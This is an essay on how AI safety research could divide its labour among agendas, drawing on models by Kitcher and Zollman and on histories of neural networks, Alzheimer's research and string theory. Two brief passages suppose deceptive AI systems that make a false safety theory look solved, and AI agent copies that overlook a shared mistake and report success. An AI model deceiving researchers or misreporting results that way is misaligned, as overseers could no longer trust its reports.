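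It is also unclear how much AI safety researchers care about credit for being first, since many work for companies that pay them well either way. A field could add rewards of its own. In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren show that a community can become more productive when some questions earn more credit than they deserve.

### When variety stops paying

The result so far assumes that the agendas fail independently and that there is enough time. The table shows how changing these assumptions affects the example. The first row uses Kitcher's own assumption that the two methods can't both succeed, which he made to simplify the algebra. The best number of researchers on A is then (kN + ln(qA/qB))/2k, or 55, where N is the total number of researchers.

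| Assumption | All on A | Even split | Best split, A to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only one of the agendas can work (k = 0.05) | 49.7% | 73.4% | 73.6% (55 to 45) |
| The agendas fail independently (k = 0.05) | 49.7% | 60.8% | 61.1% (58 to 42) |
| B can work only where A can (k = 0.05) | 49.7% | 48.2% | 49.7% (100 to 0) |
| The agendas fail independently, near deadline (k = 0.01) | 31.6% | 29.2% | 31.7% (92 to 8) |

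In the third row, B provides no insurance because it can help only when A could have worked but A's researchers didn't succeed. Putting more people on A would have been a better remedy in those cases, so every researcher who moves to B lowers the field's chance of success.

Such complete dependence is an extreme case. With k = 0.05, splitting researchers evenly between A and B beats putting everyone on A as long as B has at least about a 2% chance of being workable where A isn't. An agenda's independence can also matter more than its promise. Suppose a third agenda, C, has a ceiling of only 0.1 but could work only where A cannot. An even split between A and C gives a 55.1% chance of success, compared with 49.7% for A alone and 48.2% for an even split between A and B, which is more promising than C but depends on A.

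AI safety agendas are probably far from independent, since so many aim at the same three problems. Training methods, evaluations and most interpretability could also all become less effective at once if future systems turned out unlike today's. Agent foundations might not, so a funder who thinks it is unlikely to succeed could still reasonably support it as insurance against that possibility.

A near deadline weakens the case for splitting researchers between agendas. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to the time available, lowering k from 0.05 to 0.01 is equivalent to leaving a fifth of the time. A is then far from its ceiling, so it can still use almost everybody. An even split does slightly worse than A alone even if only one of the agendas can work, which is the case most favourable to variety. Researchers seeking credit would also all stay on A, and the field would do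 almost as well as with the best split. If the agendas fail independently, the even split overtakes A alone once the field has about a third of the original time.

This makes agent foundations hard to judge, since it may be both the most independent agenda and one of the slowest. Researchers who are confident that AGI will arrive in 2028 have a reason to concentrate on whatever seems most likely to help by then, but few can be that confident. If the near and far deadlines in the example are equally likely, the even split gives an average chance of success of 45.0%, while putting everyone on A gives 40.6%. Spreading people out lowers the chance by about 2 percentage points if the deadline is near and raises it by about 11 if it is far.

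### What the model leaves out

**Nobody knows q.** Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that a project has an objective chance of success between zero and one. Phlogiston chemists, who explained burning by the release of a substance that doesn't exist, never had any chance of understanding chemical reactions, however promising their theory once looked. On this view, q is only the bet a community would make.

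Nobody can realistically calculate the right division of AI safety researchers, but not knowing q is a poor reason to put everyone on one agenda. Suppose the field had mixed up the two ceilings, so that A's was really 0.3 and B's 0.5. Putting everyone on A would give a 29.8% chance of success, while the 58-to-42 split would still give 59.8%.

A more serious problem is that Kitcher assumes everyone can recognise a correct answer when a method produces one. Chemists can check a proposed structure against their measurements, but safety researchers often have no such check, so pursuing a second agenda raises the chance of trusting a false solution as well as the chance of finding a real one.

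Kitcher's model of rival theories fits this situation better, because the community is trying to find out which theory is true. It can put everyone on the likelier theory, or it can put enough people on each to see which one overcomes its known problems. Trying both is worthwhile when p × u₂ is greater than u₁ times the difference between the theories' probabilities of being true. Here p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, u₁ is the value of having everyone work on the true theory from the start, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the matter after trying both.

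If the theories have probabilities of 51% and 49% and p is 0.5, a trial is worthwhile even when u₂ is only a twentieth of u₁. At 80% and 20%, p would have to be above 0.6. So a trial is most valuable when opinion is closely balanced, as it is on several of the questions that divide AI safety researchers. But the model also assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems, which Kitcher himself calls "very optimistic". Safety researchers who worry about deceptive AI systems expect that a false theory can appear to have solved all its problems.

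Researchers also use work from other agendas, so B can be useful even if it never achieves its own aims. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, give an example from photosynthesis research. Justus von Liebig published a model of it in 1843 because he wanted better crops, and Adolf Baeyer published another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later researchers with different aims used parts of such models to build their own.

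Michelini and Osorio also point out that the usual models assume all scientists share the same standards, so people with the same evidence agree about which approach is better. Rival camps in AI safety often disagree even when they have the same evidence. In simulations where scientists had different standards, communities did much better when everyone reported every approach they had explored, including those they had rejected, because a colleague with different aims might find them valuable. Under certain conditions, scientists who disagreed moderately about standards were more satisfied with their results than scientists who all had the same standards.

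Agendas that build on each other can also fail together. A monitoring method that relied on interpretability would offer no protection if interpretability failed, so the more a field's agendas depend on each other, the less protection the field gets from having several.

The model also leaves out work that does harm. In the example, a useless agenda wastes only the efforts of the people who work on it. Suppose that B, besides any good it does, has some independent chance of ruining the outcome, perhaps by speeding up dangerous development. With k = 0.05, putting everyone on A becomes better than the even split once that chance exceeds about 18%. Someone who thinks a rival agenda is slightly harmful can therefore still want some people to work on it. The fiercest critics of Anthropic or of a pause presumably think the harm is larger.

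### When AI agents do the research

Extra labour strengthens the case for variety, and AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, could supply a lot of it. If they gave the field the equivalent of 1,000 researchers under the near deadline (k = 0.01), putting all of them on A would raise the chance of success to A's ceiling of 50.0%, while an even split would give 64.7%. The even split was the worse choice with 100 researchers, but with 1,000, half of the labour would add almost nothing to A's chance of success.

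Variety may also be easier to organise among AI agents. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that AI developers should aim for diverse teams of agents rather than a single superintelligent one. They draw on Kitcher and on later formal work suggesting that groups whose members search in different ways explore more possibilities and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. They say these results don't depend on the researchers being human, and that AI agents face fewer of the difficulties of working in groups.

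The results depend on the researchers being different, but a thousand copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agents which look independent may share training data and systematic errors, so their agreement can be weak evidence. He proposes spreading their work over competing approaches and choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. He also proposes that reviewers record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. His proposals draw on the study of human institutions, and he wants researchers to test them on matched groups of agents before anyone relies on them.

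The example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose that any AI model has a 20% chance of a blind spot that spoils all its research. If one model staffs both agendas, the even split's chance of success falls from 64.7% to 51.7%. Using a separate model for each agenda, with unrelated blind spots, raises it to 54.1%. The gain is modest, but the calculation leaves out a danger that may be greater. Copies of a model could review each other's work, overlook the same mistake and report that the agenda had succeeded.

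Automation could also narrow the field. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss the worry that scientists will come to prefer the questions AI handles well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith suggests that some kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences. Developers can train and check agents most easily on work with clear scores, so automated labour may go first to agendas that already produce measurable results, which could leave the field with less variety despite having far more researchers.

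### An organisation founded on neglected bets

Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, was set up to work on what the largest employers neglect. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They believe that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want to have reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can control.

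The founders don't think any one approach is very likely to provide this. They plan a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", and hope at least one succeeds. Their interests include oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors, theories of how neural networks learn, game theory (including agent foundations), and the study of the characters that language models adopt. They aim for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and want to raise $100–150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if the early work goes well.

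Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the venture even though it criticises companies like his. In *Import AI 461*, he described its bets as under-resourced and valued its freedom to raise the alarm about AI companies.

Resolution's founders want the agendas pursued in one organisation because they expect partial successes in some to fill gaps in others. For example, theorists might prove that the best strategies are safe when AI systems debate each other as a form of oversight. The proof is useless if ordinary training never produces those strategies, and learning theory could help to find out whether it does. If superintelligence is a few years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would have time to do so only a few times before it arrived.

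Kitcher's problem of critical mass is another reason to bring whole teams together. If 40 to 80 people were spread evenly over five areas, each group would have only 8 to 16. The founders rely on AI agents to multiply what such groups can do, though they admit they are not confident automation will work in time. They hope combining proofs with experiments will catch more false progress than either could alone.

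The same arrangements make the bets less independent. The research directors will have considerable freedom over their topics and hiring, but all will report to one chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. They will share funding, automation tools and probably the same few commercial AI models. They also share the belief that theory can increase confidence in time, and if that belief is wrong, most of the portfolio fails. Resolution could still be good insurance for the field, because the companies' experimental work might survive that failure. The founders recognise that urgent work could make their own organisation more uniform, and they plan to support outside groups partly for that reason.

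How much variety Resolution adds will also depend on where its staff come from. Experienced researchers are scarce, and the founders acknowledge they may recruit people other new organisations need. Hiring a researcher from an AI company's training team moves the field towards the neglected agendas, but hiring one from a small theory group may only move that person from one neglected agenda to another.

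## How much contact should rival camps have?

In Muldoon and Weisberg's model, scientists divided their work better when they could see which projects their colleagues had chosen. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when scientists also see each other's results. In models he published in 2007 and 2010, a community is sometimes more likely to reach the right answer if its members see fewer of those results.

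### When seeing less leads to better answers

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the 2007 model with two drugs. Doctors already know that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new, and they know only that its success rate is either 0.501 or 0.499. In fact it is 0.501, so B is slightly better. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better drug. Every round then has the same three steps:

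1. A doctor whose belief is above 0.5 gives B to 1,000 patients. One whose belief is below 0.5 gives them A.
2. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
3. She revises her belief using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

A run ends when every doctor uses A or when all of them are almost certain that B is better. Doctors who use B keep learning about it, so later results can correct an unlucky streak. But if everyone uses A, whose effectiveness they already know, they get no new evidence about B and never find out that it was better.

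Unlucky streaks are common because the drugs are so similar. A doctor who gives B to 1,000 patients can expect 501 successes, but by chance she will see fewer than 500 about 46% of the time. If ten doctors all use B and share all their results, their 10,000 results will still make B look worse than A in about 42% of rounds, and all ten will see the same discouraging total at once.

Zollman compared full contact with a ring, in which each person hears from only two neighbours, and a wheel, which adds one central person in touch with everybody. In the ring, an unlucky batch of results reaches only three people, so others keep testing B, and their results can eventually win back those who gave up on it. The ring was the slowest to agree and the most often right, while full contact was the fastest and least reliable. Zollman found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy across all possible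 networks of six people.

His example from real science is peptic ulcer disease. From the 1870s, some doctors blamed bacteria for ulcers and others blamed stomach acid, and both sides had some evidence. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. Most researchers then neglected the bacterial theory for over twenty years. But Palmer's stain doesn't show the responsible bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that bacteria are the main cause of ulcers. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, suggest that if Palmer's study had been less influential, researchers who didn't know about it might have kept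 looking for bacteria and found the answer sooner.

The case fits Zollman's model imperfectly. The doctors in the model are misled by bad luck, which a larger sample would correct. Palmer's sample was already large, and more biopsies with the same stain would only have strengthened the mistake. Isolation wasn't enough to correct it either, because a lone dissenter helps a community only if others hear about his results. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not publish his results and was eventually fined for the treatment.

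Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement.

### How far the result holds

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of researchers from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per researcher in each round from 1 to 6,000 (10,000 in one comparison).

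The ring had a noticeable advantage only when there were few researchers, small samples and nearly equal methods. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each, its advantage was less than 2 percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525. At 0.51, a batch of 1,000 trials makes B look worse than A about 25% of the time. At 0.525 this happens only about 5% of the time, so there are few misleading results for the ring to keep from spreading.

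In larger groups, the ring was only slightly more accurate than full contact and much slower. With 100 researchers and B at 0.501, full contact led to the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the average number of rounds rose from 20 with full contact to 1,977 with the ring.

Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to recommend sharing less data exactly when data are scarce. Researchers could share everything and still avoid agreeing too early if some of them kept testing the less popular method, or if the community demanded more evidence before dropping one. A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. The ring did better when researchers devoted 5% of their trials to the method they thought worse, but full contact did better when they devoted 35%.

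Experiments with people have had mixed results. In one described by Wu and O'Connor, teams of six had to build on earlier inventions. Teams whose members saw every innovation never reached the most advanced technologies, and less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But another study found that poorly connected groups were generally worse at solving problems.

### Is AI safety such a case?

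AI safety resembles Zollman's hard cases in some ways. Several camps have only a few dozen members. Good tests are scarce, since nobody can try a safety method on systems that don't exist yet, and small samples can hide large differences. In ten trials, a method that works 55% of the time has about a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, which would make it look worse than a method that works half the time. A method that works 51% of the time has about the same chance of looking worse after 1,000 trials. A field that chose the worse method on such evidence would lose far more than the tenth of a percentage point in success rate at stake in Zollman's original setting.

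The people at the centre of the field also have close ties. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities. A misleading result could spread through such a community as thoroughly as Palmer's did.

But AI safety probably doesn't have time for the delay. If researchers learn most about their methods when a new generation of models appears, they will not get hundreds of rounds before the median date that guests at the 2026 summit gave for AGI.

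The cause of Zollman's result may be weaker in AI safety too. His doctors learn nothing about B once they stop using it, but many safety researchers study the same models, so one camp often produces evidence that matters to another. The reassuring 0% in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have misled people, as Palmer's result did, if the interpretability team had been too isolated to hear of it.

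Camps also differ from Zollman's rings because their members share assumptions, while a researcher's neighbours in a ring may believe anything. Reducing contact between camps would therefore leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. Although the model is a reason to distrust quick agreement in AI safety, it does little to justify keeping the camps apart.

### Stubbornness, bias and distrust

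Wu and O'Connor review several other factors that help maintain a variety of approaches. Any of them can go too far and cause polarisation, in which groups settle into opposing views and stay there.

Stubborn researchers keep testing an unpopular method long enough to learn what it can do. In Zollman's simulations, stubbornness worked well when everyone shared results with everyone else. When researchers were arranged in a ring and saw results only from their two neighbors, very stubborn ones saw too little evidence to overcome their starting beliefs, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A few people who never change their minds may prevent a group from ever agreeing.

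Mild confirmation bias has a similar benefit. Gabriel and O'Connor modelled researchers who were more likely to engage with evidence that fitted their beliefs, and found that groups with a little of this bias did better than groups with none. When the bias was stronger, the community split into subgroups that engaged only with evidence that fitted their beliefs.

The findings on distrust matter most for AI safety. Fazelpour and Steel found that moderate distrust between two groups improved learning because it gave the community longer to explore. Very strong distrust nearly stopped communication and made agreement less likely. In their model, people distrust members of the other group simply for belonging to it. O'Connor and Weatherall modelled researchers who trust people less the more their beliefs differ. This kind of distrust harmed learning and could divide the community permanently.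 Members of an AI safety camp share beliefs about what is dangerous, so distrust between camps is likely to depend on differences in belief, as in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

Wu also modelled a dominant group that ignores a smaller group's results while the smaller group reads everything. The dominant group sometimes stayed with the worse theory, and the smaller group reached the truth more often. (Companies that read public research and keep their own secret gain a similar advantage.) If AI companies ignore the papers of a small theory group that reads theirs, the group could likewise be right without changing what most of the field does.

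These models don't show how stubborn or distrustful a real camp should be, because the turning points depend on quantities, such as the strength of people's starting beliefs, that nobody can measure well outside a simulation.

### What Wu and O'Connor recommend

Wu and O'Connor oppose encouraging bias, stubbornness or distrust. They also oppose limiting communication, because it delays progress on easy problems for almost no benefit, risks polarisation and goes against the norm that academics share their results.

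Rival camps can benefit from working in isolation for a while. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project produced images of the same black hole separately, using different methods, and compared them only at the end. Because the teams couldn't pass mistakes to each other, their agreement was better evidence that the image was accurate. AI safety researchers could do the same with little extra effort, for instance by having two interpretability teams examine one model separately before they compare explanations.

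For science in general, Wu and O'Connor make three recommendations:

- Funding bodies should coordinate research. They would give most of their money to the most promising approaches and regularly set aside smaller amounts for others, perhaps through long-term grants or lotteries.
- Research communities should become more demographically diverse and promote the work of people whom colleagues tend to overlook.
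- Governments should find ways to make companies share their research, possibly after a set period.

The first recommendation would be hard for funders to carry out. Somebody has to keep track of all the research under way, and Wu and O'Connor concede that it is hard to divide the money when experts disagree about which approaches are promising, as AI safety researchers do. If one funder did most of the coordinating, its preferences could also decide what the field studies. The second recommendation has fewer risks, and Wu and O'Connor expect it to bring in new hypotheses as well as preserve old ones.

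They add that some fields have too much variety and may need the opposite treatment, such as more conferences or less money for fringe research. Which treatment suits AI safety depends partly on how much contact its camps already have.

### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers have mostly studied the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, the usual academic name for work on present social harms. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways of dealing with it: radical confrontation, disengagement (which sounds closest to fragmentation), compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. They favour the last, which focuses on problems that can connect the two sides.

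Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the gap between AI safety and ethics research by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then mapped who had written papers with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

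Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between authors on the same side, safety or ethics. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. A chain of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people look more alike, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network had published on both sides. The percentages for safety authors (73.5%), ethics authors (68.2%) and everyone (83.1%) are exactly consistent with a calculation that has no separate category for these mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have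 left them out or to have assigned each one to a side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two communities.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration seems to come from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

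The two sides can read, review and answer each other's work without writing a paper together, so even a perfect count of co-authors would be weak evidence of whether they do. The study also leaves out preprints, company reports and the forums where many safety researchers publish.

The size of the gap also depends on how we define AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Research on biased facial recognition would then count, and the gap would lie within a single field. But they argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often think and talk.

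Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why the field does so little research with human participants. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines significantly less often than researchers in governance or in sociotechnical work, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. They also valued studies of people less. They still preferred such studies to other methods for current, high-risk problems, but only a little over half as strongly as sociotechnical researchers did.

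Some of this distance has practical causes. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to give up a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Supervisors can also discourage people from working across camps. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks planned to include the questions that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

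Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so the two groups are probably further apart in the wider field. Even there, one interviewee said the opportunities for bridging "didn't quite work this year", and another said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

An older ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), helps to explain how safety researchers formed their own community. It traces how several groups came together around effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety itself. The groups developed and spread these ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton University's centre for information technology policy notes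 in a summary of a talk on the research that members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, so their study explains how safety researchers came to share ideas with each other, but not how much they exchanged with ethics researchers.

### Contact between technical camps

None of these studies measures contact between the technical camps. Roytburg and Miller treat safety research as a single group, and Bo and colleagues put all technical researchers in one category, so their figures don't show whether agent foundations researchers read work on oversight, or whether evaluators answer criticism from people who study circuits.

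The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, has published some reporting on the question but no measurements. Its clearest example is mechanistic interpretability, where academic researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers take little part in mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. If they are right, poor contact is wasting work even between people who study the same kind of model.

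David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy. Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Researchers who talk only to their colleagues may exchange results every day without ever hearing from a competent critic.

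The public argument between the interpretability camps is a sign of contact. The accurate predictions in AE Studio's survey are weaker evidence of it, because a researcher can know which agenda a colleague prefers without having read the work behind it.

To measure contact, someone could start with Arb Research's list of agendas and count how often work in each agenda cites, tests or replies to work in the others. The count would have to include forum posts and comments, where many of the arguments take place. Someone would also have to read a sample of the citations, because a camp can cite a rival's paper without engaging with it.

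## What happened when other sciences backed one programme?

In artificial intelligence, Alzheimer's research and quantum gravity, one programme in each field got most of the money or the best posts for decades. The minority in artificial intelligence eventually won. Alzheimer's researchers are still arguing, and nobody has managed to test the rival theories of quantum gravity. Wu and O'Connor want funders to set aside some money for less popular approaches.

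### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the connections between simple units. His rivals worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In 1969 two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could and couldn't do. The Open University notes that people often credit the book with ending the perceptron's generous funding.

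Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), based partly on interviews with the people involved, describes several reasons why neural network research declined. The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's neural network project. The main centres of symbolic AI, at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and monopolised access to computers in the field's early years. Digital computers also suited symbolic programs and were improving much faster than the partly analogue machines that Rosenblatt and others had built. Neural network research was already in crisis by the mid-1960s, and one leading group, at Stanford Research Institute, moved to a symbolic robotics project after its neural network project ended. On this account, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) was the last of several causes of the decline.

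Concern about research funding was one motive for writing *Perceptrons*. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines although the work didn't seem to be going anywhere. Papert later admitted to some hostility and said that the field had been wasting money and effort on misleading applications. But Papert (1988) also complained that the standard history gave him a part in a "romantic story".

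Minsky and Papert's main results covered only perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections. Olazaran considers their case against multilayer networks the weakest part of their book, and neural network researchers attacked it at the time. Most of the field still concluded that the whole neural network approach had failed. Olazaran's later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), traces this official version of events to the growing institutional power of symbolic AI.

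A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Geoffrey Hinton and Teuvo Kohonen in Europe, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. They worked far from the main centres of AI, often on questions from neuroscience or psychology. The approach survived partly because researchers could pursue it in other disciplines and countries. Interest revived in the 1980s, when researchers learned to train networks with several layers, parallel computers improved, and symbolic AI struggled to reproduce some mental abilities. By 2026, nearly all leading AI systems used neural networks.

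Funders in 1969 may not have made a bad decision. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the chips needed for useful neural networks would have been unaffordable then. If so, more funding might have produced little except theory, though better theory could have brought the revival forward. Olazaran can't settle whether the decision was bad, because his method treats technical superiority as an outcome of a controversy, never as the reason one side won. His history is good evidence of what people did, but weaker evidence of whether they misjudged the technology.

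### The amyloid hypothesis

Amyloid-beta is a protein that forms plaques between the neurons of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, its build-up sets off the damage that leads to dementia. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022) reports that three decades earlier, scientists thought this hypothesis explained the disease.

APM Reports (2019) traces the narrowing of Alzheimer's research to the 1970s, when a few neurologists and leaders of the new National Institute on Aging argued that mental decline in old age was the same disease as a rare dementia of middle age. They told Congress that with enough money they would soon find a cure. Genetic studies of the middle-aged patients later pointed to amyloid. Shortly before the current drugs appeared, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mentioned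 amyloid, according to POZ, a health magazine. That was about half its Alzheimer's budget, but a project can mention amyloid to dispute its importance.

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists who said they had suffered for doubting the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease. The Free Press quotes her report that some of them called the people in control "a cabal". Ruth Itzhaki studied whether a herpes virus contributes to the disease, and one of her funding applications failed after two of its four reviewers dismissed the idea. Rachael Neve had co-led a genetic discovery that supported the amyloid hypothesis, but said an NIH official told her to work with amyloid researchers or lose her grants. In an account published by the Good Science Project, a former reviewer for the Alzheimer's Association says he would give 9 points to an application that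 didn't involve amyloid, an amyloid supporter would give it 1, and the association would tell them to agree on a score.

Rejected applicants often don't know why they failed, and some of Begley's sources had companies developing rival treatments. The most persuasive source is therefore Dennis Selkoe, a leading supporter of the amyloid hypothesis. He denied that anyone had deliberately blocked other approaches and blamed small budgets, but he told Begley that the field would be further ahead if research had been broader.

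Other supporters deny even that. Paul Aisen, who has run amyloid trials, told Begley that reviewers had a duty to choose the most promising studies and had done so. The journalist Charles Piller later made a more serious accusation. *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, an extract from his book *Doctored*, describes how a whistleblower led him to apparent misconduct in dementia research. Several scientists answered him on Alzforum, a site for Alzheimer's researchers, in comments on *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025). One, a geneticist whom Piller had counted among the cabal, wrote that only one of the book's fraud cases concerned amyloid, and that nobody had replicated that paper or relied on it much. He also pointed to evidence from dozens of laboratories and to two approved drugs, whose makers he has consulted for.

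The drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, are antibodies that remove amyloid from the brain. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported lecanemab's main trial, in which 1,795 people received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, the treated group worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66. The drug slowed decline by 27%, but a difference of 0.45 points may be too small for a patient or family to notice. Scans showed swelling or fluid in the brains of 12.6% of treated patients, usually without symptoms, compared with 1.7% on placebo.

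The result makes it hard to call amyloid a complete dead end, but it is a small gain for thirty years of work. The alternatives haven't done better so far. Columbia University researchers tested an antiviral drug in people with early Alzheimer's, as Itzhaki had long wanted, and reported in 2025 that it hadn't slowed their decline. Treatment may have come too late in the disease, but supporters of amyloid made the same excuse for their own failed trials.

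Amyloid may well have been the best lead, which would justify giving it the largest share of the money. But by Kitcher's reasoning, one more amyloid group would have added little, while a first serious test of an antiviral drug could have shown twenty years earlier whether the drug worked.

### String theory and its rivals

Physicists still lack a tested theory that combines quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. String theorists describe particles as vibrations of tiny strings. The best-known alternative, loop quantum gravity, treats space as made of discrete units.

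Lee Smolin, who has worked on both string theory and its rival, loop quantum gravity, complained in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that string theorists had come to control the careers of young theorists. At six top American physics departments, he counted 22 tenured particle physicists who had earned their doctorates after 1981, and 20 of them were known for work in string theory or related approaches. This happened without any single funder arranging it, because public agencies and universities relied on senior physicists to judge proposals and candidates, and many of those physicists had chosen string theory themselves. Smolin thought young researchers who chose anything else were risking their careers.

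Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, replied in his review *All Strung Out?* (2007) that physicists had moved to string theory because of its results. In 1996, for example, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to calculate the entropy of certain black holes and got the value that physicists had already derived by other means. Smolin's count shows that hiring was concentrated, but it is consistent with either explanation, because a department that hired purely on merit might have made the same choices if string theorists were producing the best work.

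The minority did find places to work, including groups at Penn State and in Marseille. Mike Lazaridis, who made his fortune from the BlackBerry, gave C$100 million to found the Perimeter Institute in Canada, where Smolin was one of the first researchers. The institute also hired string theorists.

As of 2026, experiments have not settled the dispute between string theory and loop quantum gravity. Strings should become visible only at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider. The collider has found none of the extra particles that many string theorists hoped for, but the theory doesn't require them to be within the collider's reach. Smolin and others hoped that light from distant explosions might reveal a grainy structure of space, because very energetic light would arrive slightly earlier or later than other light. The Fermi space telescope detected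 no such difference in a burst in 2009, which ruled out the simplest versions of the idea, but loop quantum gravity doesn't clearly predict one. A department that wanted to correct its hiring would still have no experimental result to guide it.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

None of these histories shows what the field would have done without its leaders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used early deaths to estimate this. Of 12,935 elite American life scientists, it identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

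An algorithm collected the papers closest in subject to each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life. It compared words and keywords and ignored citations and co-authorship, so it could include rivals' papers as readily as friends'. This produced 3,076 small subfields. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers from the same journal and year led by equally eminent scientists who were still alive. The scientists had to be within five years of each other in age, and the papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. For one 1998 paper in *Science* by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, they found ten matches, including a paper on hepatitis C.

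Output in the two sets of subfields had followed the same path before the deaths. Afterwards it diverged:

| Papers in the subfield | Change relative to matched subfields |
| --- | --- |
| By the dead scientist's collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of papers | +37.7% |
| By everyone else, among the least cited quarter | −2.8% (indistinguishable from zero) |

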